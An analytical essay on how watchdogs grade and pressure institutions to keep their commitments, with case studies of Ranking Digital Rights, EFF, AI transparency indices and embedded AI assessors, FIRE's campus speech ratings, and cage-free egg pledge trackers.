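Ranking Digital Rights' *Score changes since 2022* (2025) reports that ten of the 13 platforms it had graded before (77%) made progress, the same share as in the celebrated year of 2018. The number of companies that improved is a poor measure of success, because a company counts as improved whether it has added one sentence or ten policies. In 2025 the biggest gains came from Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which had started from low scores. The organisation attributed their gains to a regulatory crackdown in China and pressure from international investors. All three still published nothing about government demands for censorship or user data.

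The 2026 edition, on telecom companies, shows a similar pattern. Nine of the 12 companies improved and the average score rose from 29 to 34, though the top three from 2022 (Telefónica, Vodafone and AT&T) all slipped. The largest gains were in governance, where companies described board oversight, staff training and risk assessments. But Ranking Digital Rights' *2026 RDR Index reveals uneven progress and persistent transparency gaps* (2026) says the companies were less open about shutdowns and censorship demands than in 2022. The total score hid this decline because a company can make up for the figures it stops publishing by disclosing more about its governance.

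### Three policies before and after

The telecom company Ooredoo, which the Qatari government mostly owns, had no published privacy policy in 2019. Ranking Digital Rights' *Ooredoo Q.S.C* recommended that it publish one that users could easily find and understand. By the next edition of the ranking, it had done so. The new policy said what information Ooredoo collected and why, but not how long the company kept it or, apart from a line about legal authorities, who else received it. Ranking Digital Rights' *Ooredoo Q.P.S.C* points out that there was no Arabic version either. Ooredoo's total score was still only 6%, which seems about right for a company that had done only the minimum.

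Apple had called privacy a fundamental human right in 2018, but Ranking Digital Rights found in the governance chapter of its 2019 index that the company had "consistently failed to recognize freedom of expression as a human right". Ranking Digital Rights asked Apple for a commitment. In August 2020 Apple published *Our Commitment to Human Rights*, which refers to "our commitment to freedom of information and expression". The document also says that where national law conflicts with international human rights standards, Apple will respect national law while "seeking to respect" the principles behind the standards. The commitment is therefore weakest where a government censors by law, and it would be hard to name an act that clearly broke it.

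The index may not deserve much of the credit for Apple's human rights policy. In February 2020, 40.6% of investors voted for a human rights proposal that Apple's management opposed, according to SumOfUs' *Apple adopts landmark new human rights policy following shareholder pressure*. SumOfUs, the campaign group whose members made the proposal, also notes that Apple published the policy shortly before the deadline for the next year's shareholder motions. Ranking Digital Rights' *Apple, Inc* also mentions the shareholders and does not credit the index.

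**MTN**, a South African company, operates mobile networks across Africa and the Middle East. In 2019, Ranking Digital Rights gave it no points for explaining how it handled demands for user information. MTN published its first transparency report in November 2020 and, according to Ranking Digital Rights, cited the group as a key source of reporting standards. MTN's *Transparency Report for the year ended 31 December 2019* covers 17 countries, including Iran, and describes the steps the company follows before rejecting or complying with a government request.

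Andere, writing for Access Now in *MTN's first transparency report marks a milestone, but raises questions*, welcomed MTN's report but found serious faults in it. MTN listed three Nigerian bills, not yet law, among the rules governing interception requests. For Ghana, it named a law for which Access Now could find no public record. MTN also combined shutdown orders with requests about SIM cards in a single figure, so readers couldn't tell how many shutdowns a government had ordered. A grader who checks only whether a company has disclosed its legal framework could easily give points for a framework that doesn't exist.

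After releasing its second report in 2021, MTN deleted the first from its website without explanation. The first report had included figures on Iranian government demands, which the next two omitted. According to Ranking Digital Rights' *MTN Group Limited*, in the second report MTN blamed insufficient information and local reporting limits for the omission, and in the third it said that it owned only a minority stake in its Iranian affiliate. MTN's score rose anyway, from 23% in 2020 to 34% in 2022 and 42% in 2026, when it came second among the telecom companies.

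MTN reported more extensively on shutdowns in 2026 than any other company, but it left out Iran. Ranking Digital Rights' *MTN Group Limited* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Iranian authorities removed the chief executive of MTN's affiliate there for being slow to carry out a shutdown order. That delay may well have been the most important thing anyone at an MTN company did about a shutdown that year, and the public learned of it through the dismissal, not through MTN's figures.

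A watchdog should save a dated copy of every document it gives points for. If a company later deletes the document, the watchdog can still prove what the document contained and can also use the deletion as evidence.

### Letters that ask for one thing

A ranking with hundreds of elements gives a company no obvious place to start, so Access Now follows up the index with letters to the companies. In October 2019 it asked each of the 24 companies for an improvement in one area. Ten had answered publicly by the time the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published *Stepping up to the challenge*. Access Now reports that it wrote to 14 platforms after the 2025 index and that only Meta and Microsoft had replied by October 20. The fall from 42% to 14% is consistent with the industry caring less about such criticism than it did, though the two groups aren't quite comparable because the first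 included telecom companies.

A watchdog that counts replies can record a success even when the institution hasn't supplied the data requested. Access Now (2021) asked MTN to report how many shutdown demands it received, which authorities made them and how many it complied with, "without aggregating any of this data". MTN (2021) replied that its transparency report already had separate data for each country. But one of the categories listed in its letter combined suspended phone numbers, SIM cards, service restrictions and internet shutdowns, so the data on shutdowns was still aggregated with other data.

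The letters sometimes bring out new information. Microsoft told Access Now that it was having outsiders assess the human rights most at risk from its operations and products, and promised to share a summary. Access Now could later check whether Microsoft had kept that promise.

### How a new host can change the ranking

Ranking Digital Rights began inside New America, an American think tank. In January 2024 it moved to the World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that grades 2,000 companies on their contribution to the United Nations' development goals. It left in April 2026, according to Altiorem's *Ranking Digital Rights*, and is now an independent initiative fiscally sponsored by Superbloom Design, a nonprofit that provides its legal and financial home.

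The move to the World Benchmarking Alliance affected the evidence. The 2025 index dropped Yahoo because the company's private-equity ownership did not fit the Alliance's criteria for selecting companies. This ended a long series of grades and took a relatively strong performer out of the comparison. In 2019, when it was part of Verizon Media, Yahoo had tied for second place. A watchdog that joins a larger organisation should settle in advance who will choose the companies it scores.

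### "Who Has Your Back" and the rising bar

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, used a much simpler scorecard. Its "Who Has Your Back" reports gave companies stars for protecting users' data from government demands. *Who Has Your Back 2011* (2011) called the exercise "a race to the top" and invited companies to write in if they had improved. The graders looked at court histories as well as privacy practices. Court histories gave them some evidence of how companies behaved, because a company that fights a demand in court leaves a public record.

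No company had all four stars when the chart first appeared in April 2011. By 2013 two companies met every criterion, and by 2014 nine did. The criteria included publishing a transparency report, requiring a warrant before handing over the content of messages, and publishing its guidelines for law enforcement.

The jump in 2014 came after Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents about its surveillance programmes. EFF itself calls the revelations "a major catalyst" for the changes in company policies. The scorecard had already set out what companies should do, and the leak gave them a strong reason to do it. It's hard to say how much either would have achieved alone.

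By 2015, EFF considered its earlier criteria normal industry practice. It merged them into a single star and added four harder categories, and nine companies earned all five stars. WhatsApp earned one, although EFF had given it a year's notice that it would be included, according to Courthouse News. The same article reports that Amazon had published its first transparency report, a single page, the week before.

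EFF's stricter criteria kept the stars worth earning, because companies have no reason to improve once they all get full marks. But readers can't compare a company's stars across editions as a result. A company that changes nothing can lose stars, and its critics may then accuse it of backsliding. EFF kept the old criteria as one star, which is a sensible compromise because companies still lose that star if they stop meeting those criteria.

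In 2017 EFF graded 26 companies and added a star for those that promised to seek court review of every gag order attached to a national security letter. The FBI uses these letters to demand customer records, and the gag order forbids the company to tell anyone. SecurityWeek lists 12 companies that had made this promise. The promise is hard to check because a company under a gag order can't freely say what it did with the letter, so in most cases EFF could grade the promise but not whether the company kept it.

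EFF (2017) gave AT&T and Verizon one star each and several technology companies all five. It said technology companies had become more open as a group, but complained that telecom companies were "failing to publicly push back against government overreach". The same scorecard had covered both industries for six years, so the difference must come mostly from the companies and their circumstances. Telecom companies may have worried less about losing customers over privacy, or more about their relations with the government.

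### Asking AI developers for the evidence

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford University researchers, grades AI developers on 100 indicators of openness, from their training data to the effects of their models. For the first edition, in 2023, the researchers themselves gathered public information on ten developers, and the average score was 37 out of 100. In 2024 they asked developers to submit reports, which could include previously unpublished information, and made the reports public. The average across 14 developers rose to 58.

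Part of that rise came from the new method, because a company that fills in a form will mention things that a researcher might not find. Readers still benefited, because they could now see the information. But the average fell to 40 in the 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95 while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The researchers had changed both the indicators and the list of companies, so the 18-point drop overstates how much any one developer cut back on disclosure. The gap between IBM and xAI is harder to explain by those changes. Some companies evidently don't want to give evidence, so asking for it works only with those that do.

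### Assessors inside the company

The remaining option is to send outside assessors into the institution. Digital rights groups have tried this through the Global Network Initiative, which technology and telecom companies join voluntarily. Independent assessors examine how each member handles government demands and write a confidential report. A board that includes civil society groups, academics and investors then questions the assessors and the company. In the assessments the initiative describes, the board concluded that each company was "making good-faith efforts" to follow the initiative's principles, with improvement over time. The public sees this verdict but not the evidence behind it. The verdict is also generous, since a company can try in good faith and still fail its users.

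A company can also end its membership whenever it likes. MTN joined in 2022 and left a little over three years later without giving clear reasons. Vodafone has left too, and though it pledged to keep following the principles, the board no longer checks whether it does.

#### What METR saw in early 2026

METR, a nonprofit that assesses the dangers of advanced AI, has tried to tell readers more about the private evidence it sees. In early 2026 it reviewed a section of an Anthropic report on the risk of the company's models causing a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the private material it used, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each place where private evidence had influenced its conclusions.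 METR (2026) later revised the review in anticipation of changes to Anthropic's report, and published the original and the update together with an account of the differences.

METR also ran a month-long pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens with a statement that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Such a statement takes little effort to include and lets readers learn from the assessor whether the redactions matter, even though they can't see the redacted material.

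#### The agreements of autumn 2026

Two developers have since gone further. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

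These assessors can investigate whether a company keeps promises that no outsider could grade, such as running the safety checks it describes before it releases a model. They can ask staff why a test was late, or compare a published summary with the full results. This access could give a commitment watchdog the best evidence available.

Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners. METR works at Anthropic at the company's invitation, and an assessor who hopes to stay has a reason to be tactful, even if nobody makes a threat. Working at both companies lets METR compare them, but it also means that one organisation's habits and blind spots could affect what the public learns about each.

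The terms of publication matter as much as the terms of access. A narrow redaction may do little harm if the assessor can say whether it affected the conclusions. A delay can do more harm, because a warning about a model is much less useful after the company has released the model. An agreed scope can be the most restrictive term, because it lets the company keep a subject out of the report without redacting anything. Before relying on such a report, a watchdog should find out what the assessors were not allowed to examine, how long the company held the report back, and whether either side can end the arrangement without telling the public.

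Keeping the assessors' job separate from the watchdog's would also help. Assessors inside the company can establish what it did and publish as much as their agreement permits. A watchdog with no access to lose can then compare their findings with the company's promises and assign the grade.

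## Getting a written policy changed: campus speech ratings

FIRE can get evidence more easily than the graders of telecom and AI companies, because it grades written rules, which colleges have to show students if they want them to obey. FIRE's lawyers review any written policy that affects what students may say, including policies on harassment, posters, protests, email and the campus network. They rate each policy separately, and the college's overall rating is that of its worst policy. For example, the University of Oregon had a green light for its bias response team but a red light overall, according to The Dartmouth's *College drops to ‘yellow light’ rating* (2016).

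The table below combines the definitions in FIRE's *Spotlight on Speech Codes 2025* (2025) with the latest counts, from Jessop's *Two universities get ‘green light’ for free speech codes* (2026).

| Rating | What it means | Schools in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | At least one policy clearly and substantially restricts speech, or the college hides its speech policies behind a login | 65 (13.2%) |
| Yellow | Policies are vague enough to misuse easily, or clearly restrict a narrow kind of speech | 342 (69.4%) |
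| Green | No written policy seriously threatens student expression | 76 (15.4%) |
| Warning | The college clearly and consistently puts other values above free speech | 10 (2.0%) |

Samantha Harris, then FIRE's policy research director, told The Dartmouth that a campus-wide ban on offensive speech would get a red light. A ban on posters in residence halls would get a yellow one, because it affects much less speech.

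Public universities must obey the First Amendment whatever they promise, but most private colleges, like the University of Miami, are held only to their own commitments. In its first report, FIRE did not rate the few private colleges that would now get a "Warning". One was Brigham Young University, a Mormon institution whose students had little reason to expect it to put free speech first.

The red light for hiding a policy resembles Ranking Digital Rights' zero for non-disclosure, but it is easier to defend, since a college has no good reason to conceal a rule that students must follow. FIRE gave Amherst College a red light in 2022 after the college put its bias reporting policy behind a password. An Amherst spokesperson told The Washington Times (2022) that its speech policies "have been and continue to be publicly available". Anyone could have checked this online. Amherst's rating returned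 to yellow in the next edition.

### Twenty years of ratings

FIRE first sampled 100 leading national universities, 50 leading liberal arts colleges and 184 other major public universities, according to its *Report Finds Rampant Censorship at American Colleges and Universities* (2006). The table draws on FIRE's reports and, for the 2022 edition, on The College Fix's *National survey finds fewer colleges fail the free speech test*. Some editions came out in the December before the year in their title.

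| Edition | Schools | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 334 | 229 (68.6%) | 91 (27.2%) | 8 (2.4%) |
| 2022 | 481 | 89 (18.5%) | 68% | 58 (12.1%) |
| 2023 | 486 | 94 (19.3%) | 324 (66.7%) | 60 (12.3%) |
| 2024 | 489 | 98 (20.0%) | 320 (65.4%) | 63 (12.9%) |
| 2025 | 490 | 72 (14.7%) | 337 (68.8%) | 73 (14.9%) |
| 2026 | 493 | 65 (13.2%) | 342 (69.4%) | 76 (15.4%) |

The red share fell by 55 percentage points over the 20 years. The green share rose by 13 points and the yellow share by 42, so yellow gained about three-quarters of what red lost. The sample grew by almost half over that time, so the schools being compared are not all the same.

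The 2006 figure for red was probably too low. The red share rose to 75% in the 2007 edition, and FIRE's *Unlawful Speech Codes Thrive at Schools Nationwide* (2007) attributes the extra discoveries to more money and better research. Any new watchdog should expect to find problems in its second year that it missed in its first, which will make institutions that haven't changed appear to have got worse.

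The share of schools rated red then fell for about 15 years before rising in the 2023 and 2024 editions. In 2022, FIRE moved 12 schools from yellow to red, mostly for broader rules on harassment, bias reporting and social media. Five of the 12 belonged to the Minnesota state system, which had adopted a single harassment policy for its universities. FIRE's *Spotlight on Speech Codes 2024* (2024) again names harassment policies as the main problem.

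The Massachusetts Board of Higher Education also contributed to the recovery in 2025. It removed some loose definitions and examples of harassment from a policy that covered many campuses, and six of the state's public universities left the red list between the 2024 and 2025 editions. The five Minnesota universities were all still on it. A watchdog with a small staff should find out which rules come from a system or state board before writing to individual campuses.

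### Gould's objection to the standard

Jon Gould, a professor who had studied campus hate-speech codes, thought FIRE's first report exaggerated the problem. In a random sample of 100 colleges, he had found that 23% had rules inconsistent with the First Amendment. Only 9% had unconstitutional rules, since the amendment doesn't bind most private colleges. FIRE's figure was 69%. FIRE's *Gould’s Methodological Critique* quotes him as accusing FIRE of failing to distinguish enforceable rules from exhortation, quoting statements out of context and treating sexual harassment policies as speech codes.

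FIRE replied that its sample was larger, which is a weak argument. Gould's 23% had a margin of error of roughly eight points either way, far too small to explain a gap of 46 points, and FIRE had not chosen its own schools at random. FIRE's better argument is that administrators can punish students under any written rule, whatever its title. FIRE therefore read all the written rules, including a Texas Tech rule against web pages that could create "an atmosphere of discomfort", while Gould concentrated on hate-speech codes. Gould had also last measured those codes in 1997, nearly a decade before FIRE's first report.

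FIRE pointed out that six of the seven federal court opinions on public universities' speech codes since 1989 had struck down a harassment policy. That is good evidence that calling a speech restriction a harassment policy doesn't make it lawful. But plaintiffs tend to challenge the worst codes, so the cases don't show how many of FIRE's red-light schools would have lost in court.

Most of the gap between 23% and 69% probably comes from what each side counted. Both figures can be roughly right if a red light means only that the college has at least one bad rule in its handbooks. Readers who think it means the college is generally repressive will misread the rating.

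### Louisiana Tech

The Louisiana case began in 2016, seven years before Louisiana Tech changed anything. That August, FIRE named the demonstration policy of Northwestern State University, another public university in Louisiana, its "Speech Code of the Month". The policy limited students to one demonstration of up to two hours every seven days, in a handful of designated zones, and required them to apply 24 to 48 hours ahead. FIRE's *Northwestern State Improves Speech Code Rating by Quickly Revising Problematic Policy* reports that the university's president, Jim Henderson, had a new version ready within days. It removed the time limit and changed the designated zones to "preferred areas". FIRE raised the university's rating from red to yellow.

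Henderson later became president of the University of Louisiana system and contacted FIRE about the ratings of the system's universities. Louisiana Tech had one of the worst, and Hillyer notes that it had recently fallen from yellow to red.

According to FIRE's *Louisiana Tech earns top rating for free speech* (2024), a dozen policies kept the university from earning a green light. FIRE sent the university a memorandum analysing them, and its lawyers worked through the revisions with the university's general counsel at no charge. That winter, the university removed a sexual misconduct provision from the student handbook, and its rating rose to yellow. It revised the other 11 policies in the first three months of 2024, and FIRE gave it a green light in April, after Henderson had become president of Louisiana Tech.

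The new wording is mundane. The rule on room decorations now forbids fire hazards and anything that violates other university policies, but doesn't restrict what the decorations say. Administrators can't refuse a student group's sign because of its viewpoint, and there is a bulletin board where students can post without asking permission.

FIRE counted 32 revised policies across the system in nearly two years. But the Lafayette campus was still on the red list in 2025, so a sympathetic system president was not enough to change every campus.

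### Dartmouth

Dartmouth took much longer. The college had earned a green light in 2005 with the help of a trustee, T.J. Rodgers. In January 2013 it adopted the bias protocol, which invited reports of any "expression of hostility" towards someone because of traits such as race, religion or political affiliation. FIRE wrote to object the next month. The college's general counsel, Robert Donin, replied that Dartmouth had not begun disciplinary action over the incident that prompted the letter, but didn't discuss the policy. After two years FIRE wrote again and warned that it would withdraw the green light. Donin said the college would consider FIRE's suggestions. The protocol didn't change, and FIRE's *Dartmouth Stands By Restrictive ‘Bias Incident Reporting’ Protocol* announced the downgrade to yellow late in 2015.

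FIRE challenged the protocol by quoting Dartmouth's claim that it "prizes and defends the right of free speech". The college's statement, as quoted in FIRE's *Is Dartmouth Really Free?*, adds that this freedom exists "in the context of law and of responsibility for one's actions", so an administrator could have argued that the protocol was compatible with the whole statement.

Harris said publicly in 2016 that to regain the green light, the college would at least have to state in the policy that it would not discipline students under the protocol and would use the reports only for reporting and statistics. Kristi Clemens, an assistant dean on the team that received the reports, told The Dartmouth that only one or two of about 20 incidents a term led to an investigation. She also said her office didn't work directly with FIRE and that she didn't expect the process to change.

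In January 2018, FIRE criticised a different rule, which banned "offensive" or "hateful" material on Dartmouth's network and had earned the college a red-light rating. Mitchel Davis, the chief information officer, told a local newspaper that September, "They're right about that." But FIRE's *Dartmouth revises one restrictive speech code* records that the last of the wording banning such speech stayed on the website for nearly two more years.

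The bias protocol stayed in place until Sian Beilock became president in 2023. FIRE offered to talk to her administration, according to the press release in Legal Insurrection's *Dartmouth College Earns FIRE’s Top Rating for Free Speech*. Laura Beltz, FIRE's director of policy reform, said in The Dartmouth's *FIRE improves Dartmouth’s ‘speech code rating’ following changes to College speech policies* (2024) that the college had "reached out to us to collaborate". It is unclear who made contact first, but FIRE and the college worked together on the protocol and the college's harassment policies. The new protocol is very similar to what Harris had asked for eight years earlier. According to FIRE's summary, quoted in Conner's *Dartmouth Receives the Only Green Light of All the Ivies*, students can still report bias incidents and get support, but the college will not investigate or punish protected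 speech.

FIRE gave the college a green light rating on September 16, 2024, about 20 weeks after the arrests at the May protest. A footnote in FIRE's 2025 report dates the announcement to June 27, which would make the gap about eight weeks, but that date can't be right because FIRE still listed the college as yellow on September 5.

### Why some revisions took days and others years

| Policy | Who acted | Time from FIRE's criticism to the new rating | Change |
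|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern State's demonstration rules | President | Days | Red to yellow |
| Louisiana Tech's 12 policies | President and general counsel | Under a year | Red to green |
| Dartmouth's network rules | Chief information officer | About two and a half years | Red to yellow |
| Dartmouth's bias protocol | A new president's administration | Eleven and a half years | Yellow to green |

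In these cases FIRE identified the offending clause and could explain how to fix it, sometimes by changing only a few words. Dartmouth's old sexual harassment policy covered conduct that was "severe or pervasive", whereas the Supreme Court's standard for harassment between students requires it to be severe, pervasive and objectively offensive. Middle Tennessee State University (MTSU) completed its move to green by revising its rules on violence, emails and amplified sound. According to MTSU, FIRE admitted that these changes "may seem minor". A university can make such changes without hiring anyone or spending much money.

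Universities don't always change a policy, even when the fix is easy. In December 2022, FIRE told the University of Texas at Dallas that it could leave the red list by correcting one definition of sexual harassment or replacing it with a link to another of the university's policies. The university was still on the red list in the 2025 edition.

The seniority of the person who wanted the change seems to have mattered more than how hard the policy was to redraft. Henderson got a policy rewritten in days, while Davis agreed with FIRE and still needed nearly two years. Clemens helped run the process that FIRE wanted changed, and she defended it. Four cases can't prove this, particularly since FIRE publicises its successes. But they suggest that a watchdog should write to the most senior person who can approve the text, and write again whenever that person leaves.

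Lawsuits gave the requests more force. By 2006, FIRE's litigation project had brought down speech codes at Shippensburg University, Texas Tech, Citrus College and a campus of the State University of New York. After that, a public university's general counsel would have had reason to treat a letter from FIRE as a legal risk as well as a complaint. The threat is weaker at private colleges, although courts sometimes treat the colleges' promises as binding.

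The top grade, a green light, gave administrators something to announce. The Battalion reports that Texas A&M worked with FIRE on the wording of its policies to get one. Dartmouth could advertise that it was the only Ivy League college with a green light, which would be worth less if most colleges had one. Losing the grade also upset at least some alumni. Rodgers told FIRE that he was "deeply disappointed" by the 2015 downgrade, and the founder of an alumni free-speech group later called the yellow light "embarrassingly low".

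FIRE also persisted for 20 years. Its first two letters about the bias protocol failed, but the criticism stayed in a public database, and FIRE could raise it again when a new president arrived. A watchdog that published one report in 2013 and then lost its funding would have achieved nothing at Dartmouth.

This way of working brings the rater close to the people it rates. FIRE helps draft policies and then grades them, so a critic may reasonably wonder how strictly it judges its own wording. In May 2026, The Dartmouth's *The worst of both worlds* (2026) reported that the college would give FIRE's president, Greg Lukianoff, an honorary degree the following month. The honour doesn't mean the green light was undeserved, and anyone can repeat the assessment because the policies and rating criteria are public. But a watchdog that wants readers to trust its grades should probably refuse honours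 from the institutions it grades.

### Stopping at yellow

Of the 26 schools that left the red list in the 2025 edition, 25 moved only to yellow and one, Louisiana Tech, reached green. Beltz had told The College Fix, in a complaint about the 2022 results, that "far too many schools are revising their policies just enough" to remove the violations that attract the most attention.

The rating scale encourages administrators who want to stop the bad publicity to remove the red-light rule and leave the rest for another year. Louisiana Tech had to remove one provision to get from red to yellow, but had to revise 11 policies to get from yellow to green. If it had revised only ten of them, it would have stayed at yellow.

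Yellow-light rules can do harm in the meantime. California State University, Long Beach used a yellow-light policy against "abusive and intimidating" speech to put a graduate student, Aqsa Khan, on academic probation for a year after she sent an email criticising how administrators treated minorities. According to The College Fix, the email contained no profanity, threats or slurs.

FIRE could reward partial progress by publishing the number of flagged policies next to the colour, for example "yellow, 3 policies left". A college that went from 11 to 3 could then show its progress, and one that stayed at 11 for a decade would be easier to criticise. FIRE would need to count carefully, since a college could lower the number by merging two bad policies into one.

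### Green rules and campus practice

The ratings don't measure how administrators behave. When Northwestern State changed its demonstration policy in 2016, Henderson told The Washington Times (2016) that the university had not enforced the old one for nearly two years and that the new one reflected its "current and historic practice". If he was right, the university moved from red to yellow without changing how it treated students. The revision still had some value, because a later president could have started enforcing the old rule.

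It is more worrying when a college earns a good rating but continues to censor. Alston Ramsay, a former editor of The Dartmouth Review, objected in 2005 that Dartmouth's first green light would help the administration deflect criticism. The college had threatened to punish students, including him, for delivering newspapers to dormitories, and it still refused to recognise a fraternity it had banned over an offensive newsletter. FIRE replied that it rated formal policies and dealt with individual acts of censorship through complaints. It also argued that critics now had a stronger case, because any further censorship would violate the college's own principles. This is a good argument as long as somebody uses those principles to challenge the college, but it offers little to a student who doesn't know the rule or isn't able to fight the college.

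FIRE tries to cover practice in a separate product, the *College Free Speech Rankings*, which it launched in 2020 with the survey company College Pulse. A college's score has 12 parts. Six come from a survey of students, three from written policies and declarations, and three from how people on campus responded to speech controversies. The current edition covers 261 colleges and 62,997 students, or about 240 per college.

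The two products can give very different results. Texas A&M has a green light for its written policies, but it came 192nd and received an F in the September 2026 rankings. Texas Policy Research's *Texas Universities Earn F Rating on Free Speech* reports that students had lost confidence in the administration and that FIRE had deducted points for how the university handled several controversies.

Dartmouth rose from 224th to 35th in the 2026 edition with a score of 67.6 out of 100, which is only a D+. Raising its written speech policies from a yellow to a green rating and declaring institutional neutrality added 13 points, without which it would have scored 54.6, an F. FIRE gave the college an F on the survey measure of whether the administration supports free speech.

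FIRE deducted only four points for two controversies in 2024. In one, the college refused to appoint Nicole Nguyen, a scholar who had publicly supported pro-Palestinian student protesters, although the department had backed her unanimously. In the other, administrators postponed a lecture by Alice Rothchild, a member of Jewish Voice for Peace, citing a scheduling problem that she denied having. FIRE's list of controversies omits the 89 arrests, possibly because FIRE judged that they did not punish protected speech. A college can evidently gain more points by rewriting a few policies than it loses in two disputes over speakers.

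Sean Westwood, a Dartmouth professor who directs a polarisation research lab, told The Dartmouth that surveys like FIRE's tend to have very small samples and may not represent the whole college. Sam Levey, who chaired the committee behind the college's 2025 revision of its free expression policies, objected to the rankings themselves because a small change on campus can move a college a long way. Yale, for example, climbed 97 places, from 155th to 58th, when its score rose six points, from 56.46 to 62.46. Its written policies still had a yellow-light rating. Olson reports in *Yale Improves Its FIRE Ranking By 97 Spots* that FIRE credited both a new bonus for institutional neutrality and an improvement in how comfortable students felt. The bonus was worth three points, half the size of the increase.

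### Lawsuits, legislatures and Washington

FIRE doesn't claim all the credit for the fall in red lights. Beltz told *Diverse: Issues In Higher Education* that lawsuits might explain it, and 17 states had by then banned "free speech zones", the small areas to which some colleges confine protests. FIRE's *Spotlight on Speech Codes 2022* found such zones at 5.2% of colleges, about a third of the share in 2013. If a college abolishes its zone because state law requires it, its rating will improve, but the rating didn't cause the change. FIRE also says that state laws contributed to the clusters of green-light schools in Virginia, North Carolina, Arizona and Mississippi.

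Legislatures can restrict speech as well as protect it, but the ratings cover only a college's own rules on student expression. Henry (2026) points out in *FIRE report gives 14 Ohio universities yellow light ratings* that an Ohio law regulating classroom discussion took effect in 2025. Even so, no Ohio university had a red-light rating in 2026.

The federal government hasn't always pushed colleges in the same direction as FIRE. In its 2016 edition, FIRE complained that pressure from the Department of Education was leading more colleges to restrict speech, but the share of colleges rated red had still fallen from 75% to 49.3% since 2007. Federal policy can't explain that part of the decline. In 2020 the department reversed course and required colleges to adopt the Supreme Court definition of sexual harassment that FIRE had long recommended. In 2025, Ryan Ansloan of FIRE told The College Fix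 that federal pressure "likely outweighs any other" when the government fully applies it to a campus. He added that students, alumni, trustees and faculty often attract officials' attention in the first place.

Comparing public and private colleges gives a rough idea of how much the law contributed. In 2006, FIRE found unconstitutional speech codes at more than 73% of public universities, while the red share for all schools was 68.6%, so private colleges must have done somewhat better than public ones. By 2026 private colleges were doing worse, with 24.6% rated red compared with 9.8% of public universities. Both groups had faced the same ratings for 20 years, but only the public universities had to obey the First Amendment and most of the new state laws, so legal pressure probably accounts for much of the difference. But the red share also fell considerably at private colleges, and the ratings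 are one plausible reason.

The ratings and the political pressure may not be separate causes. The Trump administration had frozen billions of dollars in federal funds for universities. Olson cites a report in the magazine Air Mail that the administration was using FIRE's rankings as an informal benchmark and had largely spared Yale, partly because Yale's rank was rising. FIRE had asked that nobody use its metrics to punish universities. If the report is right, a college that revises its speech code to protect its federal funding is responding to both the ratings and the political pressure.

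## Making a broken promise costly: food, retail and other corporate pledges

A supermarket that promises to stop selling eggs from caged hens has to change what it buys and keep paying for the change, whereas a university can often fix a speech code by changing a few words. *Crunch time for cage-free* (Bollard and Buckland, 2025) puts the extra cost to American producers at 19 cents a dozen. A company can therefore collect praise for the promise and then save money by breaking it, unless someone makes breaking it more expensive than keeping it.

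### How campaigners won the pledges

Animal-welfare groups began asking companies to give up eggs from caged hens in the 1990s, but most of the pledges date from 2015 or later. McDonald's made one in September 2015, and a Humane Society official quoted by Fortune (2016) credited it with starting a landslide. Target followed in January 2016, promising to sell only cage-free eggs by 2025. By mid-2025, more than 2,700 companies had made similar pledges.

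Campaigners used private meetings, protests, undercover footage and shareholder resolutions. In 2018 Founders Pledge, which advises donors, looked for evidence that these tactics had worked. It found that many large companies had announced pledges right after a campaign against them, some in joint press releases with the campaigners, and that new pledges stopped when the campaigns paused. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, a research review for animal advocates, warns that such case studies can't prove cause and effect. Still, the timing is hard to explain by customer demand alone, because customers' tastes don't change that quickly.

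The cage-free pledges were unusually easy to score, since each had a named company, an observable act and usually a date. But "cage-free" still needed a definition, because some henhouses have doors that can shut the birds back into cages. Compassion in World Farming, a British charity, asks companies to rule out such henhouses in writing.

The deadlines were the weak part of these pledges. Faunalytics notes that many companies set them in response to campaign pressure, or copied a common benchmark year, without working out how long the change would take. Leading American restaurants and convenience stores that kept their pledges took 6.57 years on average, so a company that promised in 2015 to change by 2025 had enough time if it started promptly. But an executive who signed such a pledge could expect a successor to pay for the change.

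### What the trackers count

Compassion in World Farming runs EggTrack, which follows companies chosen for their size, egg use and influence. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of 95 animal groups, publishes an annual report on whether companies fulfil their pledges, and ChickenWatch keeps a running database. The Business Benchmark on Farm Animal Welfare grades 149 global food companies on how they treat farm animals in general. The headline figures from these four sources look contradictory.

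| Source of the figure | What it counts | Share fully cage-free |
|---|---|---|
| Open Wing Alliance, July 2025 | Pledges due in 2024 or earlier | 92% |
| ChickenWatch, February 2026 | Pledges due in 2025 or earlier | 64% |
| EggTrack, latest edition | 415 commitments due in 2025 | 48% |
| Business Benchmark, latest edition | Companies that use eggs, with or without a pledge | 18% |

Sarfas (2025) reported the 92% rate in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* and thought it boded well for the following year. That optimism proved wrong because more than 1,000 pledges, about 40% of the total, fell due in 2025. ChickenWatch's 64% combines those pledges with earlier ones that companies had mostly kept, so the rate for 2025 alone must be lower, as EggTrack's 48% suggests. Trackers should report results separately for each deadline year so that pledges kept earlier don't hide a bad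 year.

The benchmark's 18% is low partly because many of its companies made no pledge. FarmingUK's *Global food giants lag behind on animal welfare commitments, report warns* puts the share with pledges at 69%, so at most about a quarter of those companies had fulfilled them.

EggTrack also publishes an average, which makes the industry look better than it is. According to Foodservice Footprint's *Egg challenge not quite cracked*, the average company is now 85% cage-free, up from 75% in 2023. But the average covers only companies that report their progress, so a company that is doing badly can raise it by not reporting. According to Compassion in World Farming's *EggTrack* page, companies reported on 56% of the 88 global commitments in 2023 and averaged 64%. If companies had made no progress on the rest, the average across all 88 would have been 36%.

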